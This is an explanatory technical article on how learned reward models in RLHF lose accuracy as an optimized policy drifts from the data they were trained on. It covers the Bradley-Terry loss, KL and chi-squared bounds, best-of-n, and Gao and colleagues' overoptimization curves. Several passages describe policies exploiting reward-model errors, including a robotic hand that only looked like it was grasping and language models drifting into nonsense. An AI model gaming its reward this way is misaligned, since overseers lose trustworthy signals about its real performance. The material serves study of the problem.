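# How Learned Reward Models Fail When an Agent Leaves the Data They Were Trained On

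## What a reward model is and which data it learns from

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the behavior of an AI system. Its developers train it on human judgments of that behavior, then train the system itself to get high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks in which people can recognize good behavior but cannot easily define it. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers or the better of two backflips, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-executed backflip. The reward model learns from a limited number of such choices and then scores attempts that no person has looked at.

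In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, today usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models this way too, with the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or part of one) as the action, and the full response as a trajectory, meaning one whole stretch of behavior. A chess program gets its reward from the result of the game, but a chatbot has no such result, so a reward model supplies the reward.

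The reward model is meant to predict the true reward, and the score it actually gives is the learned reward. The policy trains only on the learned reward, so any difference between the two becomes part of its training objective.

### From comparisons to a policy

The current pipeline goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The policies started from random parameters, with no human play to imitate. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in its environment and was updated to increase the learned reward. The software sent pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior to human contractors, who needed three to five seconds to choose between them. The reward model kept retraining on all the comparisons collected so far. Contractors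 judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

With language models, developers usually take the steps one after another. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard form. It begins with a base policy, the policy from which optimization starts. For a chatbot, this is a network that has already learned to imitate human text and, as a rule, human demonstrations of good answers. The developers then:

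1. sample outputs from the base policy and ask people to judge them, typically by choosing between two responses to the same prompt;
2. fit the reward model to those choices;
3. optimize the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high score from the reward model.

Casper and colleagues note that developers repeat the cycle in practice. Many experiments run it only once and freeze the reward model, so it receives no further training while the policy changes.

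The sampled data are the outputs that people labeled in the first step, and in this scheme they all come from the base policy. The reward model therefore has plenty of evidence about the kinds of output that the base policy often produces and little or none about the rest. In the third step, the policy changes, and so do its outputs. Coverage refers to whether the sampled data still include the kinds of output that the current policy produces. A frozen reward model gets no new data as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues instead drew comparisons from the agent's latest behavior throughout training, so their sampled data changed along with the policy.

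### The Bradley-Terry loss

A comparison yields a choice and no score, so the fitting step needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of this work takes the rule from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the learned rewards of two outputs, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

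When two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers either option is 50%. The chance for the higher-scoring option is 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 98% when they differ by 4. For a clip of a robot or a game, the score r is the sum of the rewards at each step. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

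Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output), summed over all comparisons.

Suppose the model scores A two points above B. The loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. Each training step raises the score of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected output. That probability is 0.12 if the person chose A and 0.88 if the person chose B. Comparisons that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore hardly change it.

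People also make careless mistakes, even when one clip is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 88% in the example to 84%, and keeps the prediction from going above 95%, however large the difference in score.

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction, and hence the loss, unchanged, so the data cannot determine the overall level. Researchers set that level by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model so that the base policy scores zero on average. A score of zero therefore does not mark a boundary between good and bad. With language models, both responses in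 a comparison answer the same prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt also cancels out. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. For an output unlike anything in the sampled data, the comparisons do not determine even the score differences, and the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

### KL divergence and the KL penalty

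To study what happens as the policy moves away from the base policy, researchers need a measure of how far it has gone. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π, a base policy π₀ and a prompt x, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the current policy is to produce the output than the base policy was. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the current policy always gives one answer, and the base policy gave that answer with a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

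Developers commonly build this measure into the training objective. Instead of maximizing the learned reward alone, the policy maximizes

average learned reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the number β sets the price of moving away. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward, and it keeps the language fluent.

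The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, quote from earlier work. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ).

With β = 1, overrating an output by 2 points multiplies its odds against a correctly scored output by e², about 7.4. With β = 0.5, the same error multiplies them by about 55. But an output that the base policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. The penalty thus holds the policy to outputs that were already plausible under the base policy, which protects only if the base policy's behavior was worth staying close to.

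### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs from the base policy for the same prompt, score each with the reward model and keep the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimization. Researchers like the method because its distance from the base policy follows from n alone:

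KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If we rank every output the base policy might produce by learned reward, and u is an output's place in that ranking from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), then a single draw from the base policy is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. An output at place u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under best-of-n as under the base policy, which is at most n times as likely. The average logarithm of that ratio, over the outputs that best-of-n selects, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

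The divergence grows slowly with the number of samples. Sixteen samples give 1.8 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to 1,000 samples, which give about 6 nats, and then to 60,000, which took sixty times the computation and added about 4 nats, for a total of about 10.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though much of the literature treats it as an equality. In their counterexample, a policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favors 1. Best-of-n can at most return 1 every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above assumes that the same output almost never appears twice among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. That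 probability is usually tiny for responses of a paragraph or more, so the formula is close to exact at moderate n, but it can be badly off for one-word answers.

### Gold reward models

Checking whether a policy has truly improved, or has only learned to score well on the reward model, requires the true reward at many points during optimization. Human judges would have to provide a great many labels for this. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human contractors with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward in the underlying task. They could do this because Atari games have a built-in score, which written answers lack.

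Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human judges. OpenAI had trained this model, which has 6 billion parameters, on human comparisons for its InstructGPT language models. The researchers called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model. Since the gold model can easily score any output, they could track the true reward throughout optimization and see where overoptimization began, the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

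Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Casper and colleagues give examples of the second mismatch. In one experiment, a robotic hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object, but the human judges saw only flat images, so the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as though it was reaching for the object. They also cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. A gold model trained on such judgments would count the judges' mistakes as true reward, so gold-model experiments don't measure how much a policy gains by fooling people.

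The two models may also be too similar. Gao and colleagues built both the proxy and the gold model from language models in the GPT-3 family, and they warn that correlation between reward models might keep the results from transferring to the real setting. If the proxy and gold models tend to err on the same outputs, the experiment probably makes the proxy look better than it would against human judges.

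*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies the same method to reward models that write out their verdicts as text. Those that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on a fixed test than those that answered at once, but they usually did worse when a policy trained against them. Accuracy on data like the sampled data did not by itself predict how useful a reward model would be in training.

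### Where learned reward models are in use in 2026

In 2022 and 2023, the reward model was central to the final stage of training a language model. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace what has changed since then in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. InstructGPT's training began with demonstrations, followed by a reward model and then reinforcement learning. Meta's Llama 2 used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. By 2025, with DeepSeek-R1, large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards had become the main method. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they are used mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution.

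Open-ended tasks such as writing and conversation have no such check. For these tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies to each response. The grader is often a generative reward model, which writes its judgment as text. *RRC* (2026) contrasts this with a conventional, or discriminative, reward model, which passes the response through a language model and converts the last layer's output into a single number.

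*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the most complete move away from conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced them with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model. The policy itself does the grading, and training improves its answers and its grading together, with only a small set of human annotations. Other developers still use conventional reward models. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes combining them with fixed rules and generative reward models for general tasks. In the team's assessment, conventional reward models train efficiently and give steadier scores than generative ones but are easier to exploit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3, though developers often document the practice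 only in part. Most of this evidence comes from companies that release their models' weights, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google do.

Replacing the single-number reward model with a rubric grader leaves much of the problem in place. The grader is still a trained network whose verdicts can be wrong on unfamiliar outputs, and the policy still trains on those verdicts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes the drawback of rubrics as a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier.

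Reward models for robots are less well documented. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes one for self-driving cars, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on people's judgments of which of two simulated drives was more ethical. This is a research design, not evidence that any manufacturer trains its vehicles this way.

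## What it means for an agent to leave the sampled data

A reward model learns from one set of outputs and then scores another. Its scores can become less accurate when the policy starts to produce outputs that were rare or absent in the sampled data, even if people's standards and the reward model itself stay the same.

Statisticians call this covariate shift, an idea that *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits to Shimodaira. The inputs follow a different distribution in use than in training, but the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals that treat different populations, although the link between symptoms and disease is the same in both.

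For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is a person's choice between them. When an agent leaves the sampled data, the chance that responses A and B turn up changes, but the chance that people prefer A to B stays the same. Either new prompts or a new policy can cause this shift. A reward model that learned from casual questions faces a shift when users ask about contracts, even if the policy is still the base policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) measures the two effects separately because they have different causes and remedies. The rest of this section keeps the prompts the same and changes only the policy.

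### Support and coverage

An output lies in the support of the sampled data if the base policy could have produced it, however unlikely that was. This is a very weak condition for language models. They compute each token's probability with the softmax function, which is always above zero. Every possible response therefore has some positive probability, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An output can still fall outside the support if the sampling software discards the least likely tokens, or if a robot's controller always takes the same action in the same situation.

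Coverage depends on how often such outputs occur. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on about 90,000 pairs, or 180,000 responses. If the base policy produces a kind of response once in 1,000 attempts, a collection of that size would contain about 180 examples of it. The collection would almost certainly contain no examples of a kind that the policy produces once in a billion attempts, even though that kind lies in the support.

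The density ratio w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y) measures how far the current policy π has moved from the base policy π₀ on a response y. It is the product of the ratios at each token, so small changes compound quickly over a long response. If the current policy is 10% more likely than the base policy to choose each of 100 tokens, it is about 13,800 times as likely to produce the whole response.

Researchers summarize the ratios in several ways. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the average ratio over the new policy's outputs, and also a much stricter measure, the largest ratio for any output. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the share of the new policy's outputs whose ratio is at least some number M. For all three measures, a higher number means worse coverage.

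### How large the error can become

Let e(y) be the learned reward of an output y minus its true reward. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so the two rewards need a common zero point. We can choose one that makes them agree on ordinary outputs.

The average error under the new policy is the amount by which the learned reward overstates the policy's true performance. A KL penalty makes no difference to this gap, because it lowers both totals equally. We can rewrite the average using only outputs from the base policy, if we weight each one by its density ratio:

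average of e(y) over π = average of w(y) · e(y) over π₀.

Reweighting the base policy's outputs to represent the new policy works only if the base policy can produce every output the new policy can, a condition called support.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Here that gives

|average error under π| ≤ √(average of w² over π₀) · √(average of e² over π₀).

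The second factor is the root of the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it learned from. The first factor depends only on how the policy has changed, and it has a close connection to the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average of (w(y) − 1)² over π₀.

Multiplying out the square gives the average of w², minus twice the average of w, plus 1. The average of w over the base policy is exactly 1, because it adds up the new policy's probabilities. The average of w² is therefore 1 + χ², and the bound becomes

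|average error under π| ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · mean squared error on the data ).

Tang and colleagues prove this result and call the factor √(1 + χ²) a coverage coefficient. The quantity 1 + χ² equals the average density ratio over the new policy's outputs, the measure Huang, Block and colleagues use. Some papers, including theirs, define χ² with a factor of one half, which makes the average ratio 1 + 2χ².

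### One answer in a thousand

Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from the base policy is in verse. The reward model overrates every answer in verse by 5 points and scores all the others correctly. Its average error on the base policy's outputs is 0.005 points, and its mean squared error is 25/1,000, or 0.025.

An accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain one answer in verse and one in prose, so the problem can make the model misrank at most that share of pairs. A test set of 10,000 pairs would include about 20 such pairs, while chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about half a percentage point. The noise in human labels is also much larger than the effect. Casper and colleagues report rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects for agreement among annotators or between annotators and researchers.

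If a policy writes only verse but keeps the verse answers in the same proportions as before, each becomes 1,000 times as likely. The KL divergence is then log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and 1 + χ² is 1,000. The bound on the average error is √(1,000 × 0.025) = 5, which equals the actual average error.

The bound is exact here because the density ratio and the error are both zero for prose, and each takes a single value for verse. A policy that moved toward some other rare kind of answer could reach the same divergence with no error. But optimization favors outputs with high learned rewards, and among outputs of equal quality, those are the ones the reward model overrates.

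Best-of-n sampling can reach these answers without any training. The chance of drawing at least one answer in verse is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for n = 1,000. To see the effect on the true reward, suppose the quality of the prose answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all the verse is of average quality. Every answer in verse then scores 5, which is higher than almost any prose answer scores.

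| Samples (n) | Chance of drawing verse | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward peaks between 10 and 1,000 samples and then falls back to the level of a single random answer. This overoptimization comes from an error on 0.1% of the base policy's outputs.

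Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, so 1 + χ² is at most n, and the average error is at most √(n × mean squared error). Huang, Block and colleagues find the same term in their analysis. They construct cases in which best-of-n loses about that much, because sampling with a large n turns up rare outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. They also show that any method that chooses outputs using a base policy and an imperfect reward model will, in some cases, fall short of a better policy by at least a quarter of √((1 + χ²) × mean squared error), where χ² is now the divergence of that better policy from the base policy. A better method can therefore outperform best-of-n, but it can't remove the dependence on coverage.

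### Why KL divergence is a poor guide to the error

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while 1 + χ² averages the ratio itself. The logarithm makes very large ratios look moderate.

A policy that writes verse 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy has an average error of 0.5 points and a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. If the overrated kind of answer were much rarer, one in a million, and the reward model overrated it by 158 points, the mean squared error on the data would still be 0.025. A policy that gave such answers 10% of the time would have a KL divergence of 1.06 nats, about three times as much as before, but its average error would be 15.8 points, about 32 times as much. 1 + χ² would rise from 11 to about 10,000, so √(1 + χ²) would grow by roughly the same factor as the error.

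The example shows why a small KL divergence does not by itself guarantee a small error, although an error of 158 points is extreme and a reward model with a limited range of scores could not make it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that chi-squared divergence, unlike KL divergence, measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. They use this to design a penalty with guarantees against overoptimization.

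Tang and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels usually aren't enough to calculate the mean squared error in the bound, because nobody observes the true reward. Sriraman and Block object to squared error itself, because doubling every learned reward changes the error but not which outputs best-of-n picks. They prefer to count how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two base-policy outputs is better. By that measure, the reward model in the verse example is wrong at most 0.2% of the time. Their measure fits the way developers train and test reward models, but they also show that a low rate of disagreement does not guarantee a small loss in average true reward. Squared error remains the better measure when the size of the loss matters.

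Even a test on fresh outputs can miss the problem. If developers compared pairs of answers from the all-verse policy, the reward model would rank them perfectly, because every answer gets the same 5 extra points. They would see the error only if they compared verse with prose.

### Where the errors come from

The bound takes the reward model's errors as given. These errors can have several causes, and more data from the base policy helps with only some of them.

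Sometimes a reward model errs because it has too few labels. A data set of 2,000 responses would contain about two answers in verse, and two careless judgments could make the model overrate verse in general. A data set of 180,000 responses would contain about 180 answers in verse, nearly all of them paired with prose. If people liked verse and prose equally, a model that favored verse by 5 points would have a high loss on these comparisons, and training would lower its scores for verse. More labels on the base policy's outputs reduce this kind of error, though slowly for rare outputs.

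A model may also be unable to fit the true reward everywhere, however much data it has. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the example of fitting a straight line to a quadratic function. Suppose the function is x² and the data lie evenly between 0 and 1. The best line, x − 1/6, is off by at most 1/6 in that range, but at x = 3 it gives about 2.8 when the true value is 9. A different line would fit well around x = 3. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) similarly notes that an over-constrained model may fit the data well only in some regions.

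Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimization to the policy moving away from the outputs that people labeled. With unlimited labels, training finds the reward model that best fits people's choices between outputs of the base policy. After the policy changes, different parameters would generally fit better, and more labels on the old outputs will not produce them. One remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to the labeled outputs that the current policy favors. It is less clear how much this error matters for large neural networks, which can fit much more complex functions than straight lines. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* cites evidence that very large models handle covariate shift better.

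In other cases the model could represent the true reward, but the data do not determine which function it should learn. Zhao (2026) illustrates this in *From Approximation to Emergence* with addition modulo 5, where each sum is replaced by its remainder after division by 5. Suppose a network is trained on 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A table of these three answers and the rule of addition both fit the data perfectly, but they differ on 2 + 4, where the rule gives 1 and the table has no entry.

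If every longer answer in the sampled data is also more accurate, a model that rewards length fits the labels as well as one that rewards accuracy. But the two models would give very different scores to a policy that writes long, inaccurate answers. Casper and colleagues note that several reward models can fit the feedback even with infinite data, because endless labels on one kind of output may contain no evidence about another. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) are more hopeful, arguing in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that infinite data would be enough for a sufficiently large model to learn the correct reward, provided that the data come from the right distribution.

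### Failures that look similar

An agent that earns a high learned reward, or that was trained on a reward model, can behave badly without any covariate shift. Failures with and without covariate shift have different remedies, so it matters which kind has occurred.

The human labels may have been mistaken, as with the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. In that case, the reward model correctly predicted the judges' choices. Developers can check for mistaken labels by showing the agent's current outputs to the same judges under the same conditions. If the judges agree with the high scores, the problem lies in the judgments, but if they disagree, the reward model has failed to predict them. Both problems can occur at once, since people may find an agent's new behavior harder to judge than its old behavior.

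Random noise can also inflate the learned reward. Suppose that all outputs are equally good and that the reward model adds an independent random error to each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs will then have an average error of about 1.8 points. This happens even if all 16 come from the sampled data and the model is equally accurate on every kind of output, because choosing the highest score favors outputs with large positive errors. The bound also covers this case, because best-of-16 makes those with the largest positive errors up to 16 times as likely. The error grows slowly, reaching only 3.2 points for the best of 1,000. It can become much larger when the policy reaches a kind of output on which the model is badly wrong.

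Ordinary overfitting also differs, because a held-out test reveals it. A model that has memorized noise in its training labels does worse on new labels from the same source, whereas the model in the verse example passes such a test. Huang, Zhan and colleagues call overoptimization a counterfactual problem because the data don't show what would happen if the policy chose alternatives outside the data's coverage.

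A policy may generalize badly even when the reward is correct. Casper and colleagues describe agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in a new setting because that goal was correlated with the right one during training. Leike and colleagues add that an agent may never explore enough to find the behavior that a correct reward favors. In these cases, the reward model gives the bad behavior a low score whenever it evaluates that behavior, so further training can sometimes repair the policy. This is one reason Leike and colleagues consider a shift more serious for the reward model than for the policy.

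### Drifting away and starting elsewhere

A language model usually leaves the sampled data gradually. At the start of optimization, it is the base policy, so every density ratio is 1 and χ² is zero. The reward model is then as accurate on the policy's outputs as it was in testing. As the policy moves toward higher scores, the density ratios of overrated outputs grow along with those of good ones.

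A KL penalty limits this drift but doesn't prevent it. Suppose verse and prose are equally good, and the policy exactly optimizes the penalized objective. With β = 1, the 5 extra points multiply the odds of verse by e⁵, or 148, and its share of the answers rises from 0.1% to 13%. With β = 0.5, the share rises to 96%. Because the drift is gradual, developers can track the KL divergence and stop early or collect new labels while most outputs are still familiar.

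An agent trained from scratch may begin far from the sampled data. If the comparisons came from a skilled policy and the new agent starts by acting at random, the density ratios are very large before any optimization. At this stage the reward model's errors need not favor the agent, since the model may underrate a promising first attempt as easily as it overrates a useless one. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model must be accurate on states the agent has never visited, to steer the agent toward good behavior and away from bad. They also show an example from Atari games in which an agent trained from scratch on a frozen reward model learned to exploit it.

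How far an agent has moved from the sampled data depends on how much its behavior differs from the behavior that people have judged. Starting from random parameters does not by itself put an agent outside the data. Christiano and colleagues trained agents from scratch, and these agents stayed close to the data because people kept comparing their behavior as it changed.

### An agent that emits random tokens

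We can test these definitions on an extreme hypothetical case. An agent writes 100 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a reward model trained only on comparisons between fluent answers scores the result.

Support holds because the base policy gives every string of tokens some positive probability, but coverage can still be poor. Suppose the base policy typically gives a randomly chosen next token a probability of one in a million. The random agent chooses it with a probability of one in 50,000, which is 20 times as high. Over 100 tokens, the density ratio is about 20¹⁰⁰, or 10¹³⁰, and the KL divergence is about 300 nats, compared with only about 10 nats for best-of-60,000 sampling. In 180,000 responses from the base policy, the expected number of such random strings is around 10⁻¹²⁵.

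The error bound is useless at this distance. The factor √(1 + χ²) is at least 10⁶⁵, so the bound allows any score a reward model could give. The reward model may well still correctly give gibberish a low score, especially if its developers built it from a language model that had already learned what normal text looks like. That knowledge would have to come from the earlier training, since the comparisons contain no gibberish. This is the only source of error above in which the data don't determine the right score, and more comparisons between fluent answers would not change that.

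A low score for gibberish would not be enough to train the agent either. Reinforcement learning works from differences in reward between the things an agent tries, and at first this agent tries only random strings. People would call nearly all of them equally worthless, so any large difference in their learned rewards is an error, and the agent would train on it. Casper and colleagues report that language models often learn to produce nonsensical text when developers optimize them without a KL penalty, which suggests that reward models can overrate nonsense. This evidence is indirect because those models started out fluent. For a random agent to become fluent, the learned reward would have to rise at every stage between gibberish and fluent text, although people have judged only fluent outputs.

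## How reward errors grow as a pretrained model is optimized

A pretrained language model moves away from the sampled data gradually, so researchers can measure the true reward at each distance. Gao and colleagues made the first detailed measurements in 2022, using the 6-billion-parameter gold model and the smaller proxies described earlier. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

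### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The base policy scores zero, and one point equals one standard deviation of the gold model's scores. The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

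*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains why d, the square root of the KL divergence, is a natural unit. A small change in a policy changes its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Reward plotted against d should therefore start as a straight line. In the paper's training runs at Anthropic, the learned reward rose in a roughly straight line.

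For best-of-n, *a* is the initial slope, the gold reward gained per unit of d at the start, and *b* sets how sharply the curve bends down. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), half of what it would be if the initial slope had held. At twice that distance, the gain is gone. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and the policy is back at its starting level at 16 nats.

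The decline is more gradual in reinforcement learning because log d grows more slowly than d. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a small change in b can move it far. If a is 1 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats, and the gold score at the peak rises from 1.4 to 1.8. The formula cannot hold very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without this flaw, but one made worse predictions at larger distances and the others needed an extra parameter.

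Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out candidates, without deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose when they had data for up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They connect the coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. For each extra point of learned reward, the average true reward then rises by

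variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half of every gain in the learned reward. Such noise makes the true reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore use noise to explain how far *a* falls below the slope of the learned reward. They attribute *b* mostly to outputs outside the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves and did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

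The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and here it scored the pothole above the correct answer.

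### Larger reward models, more labels and larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell, using 90,000 training comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fit all the proxies and only *b* fell as they grew, so a larger proxy gave about the same early progress per unit of d but a later decline.

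More labels also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the coefficients. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training longer on the same labels did not help. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655.

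When the researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

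### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the policy followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence as it did without a penalty, but settled at some point along the curve instead of continuing. Training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence would have given the same gold score.

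The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. A likely reason is that the penalty depends only on how the probabilities change. Raising the probability of a good answer incurs the same penalty as raising the probability of an equally likely answer that the proxy overrates.

This result may not hold in other setups. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with one policy size and one proxy size, and they warn that the outcome could depend on the training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also discourages large changes from one update to the next, which slowed the policy's movement even without a penalty. Bai and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001 points per nat of divergence. Divergence in their runs was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the policy's reward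 by less than 0.1 points, and they suspected that it was unnecessary.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues instead compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

### How much improvement a set of labels can support

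*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the gain in true reward depends on the number of labels. It first derives a limit on the gain that any method could achieve from M comparisons.

Their theory assumes a fixed collection of possible responses. The true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The base policy chooses among the suitable responses without any information about their rewards, while the optimized policy can use the comparisons. If its average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, its gain in average true reward is at most

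σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The proof limits the gain in two ways, and the smaller limit applies.

The first step limits the gain using only the divergence, K. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so its rewards follow the normal distribution. High rewards are rare under that distribution, so a policy that obtains them often must differ from the base policy. By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of this sum is σ√(2K), so the limit grows with the square root of the divergence, as the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves does.

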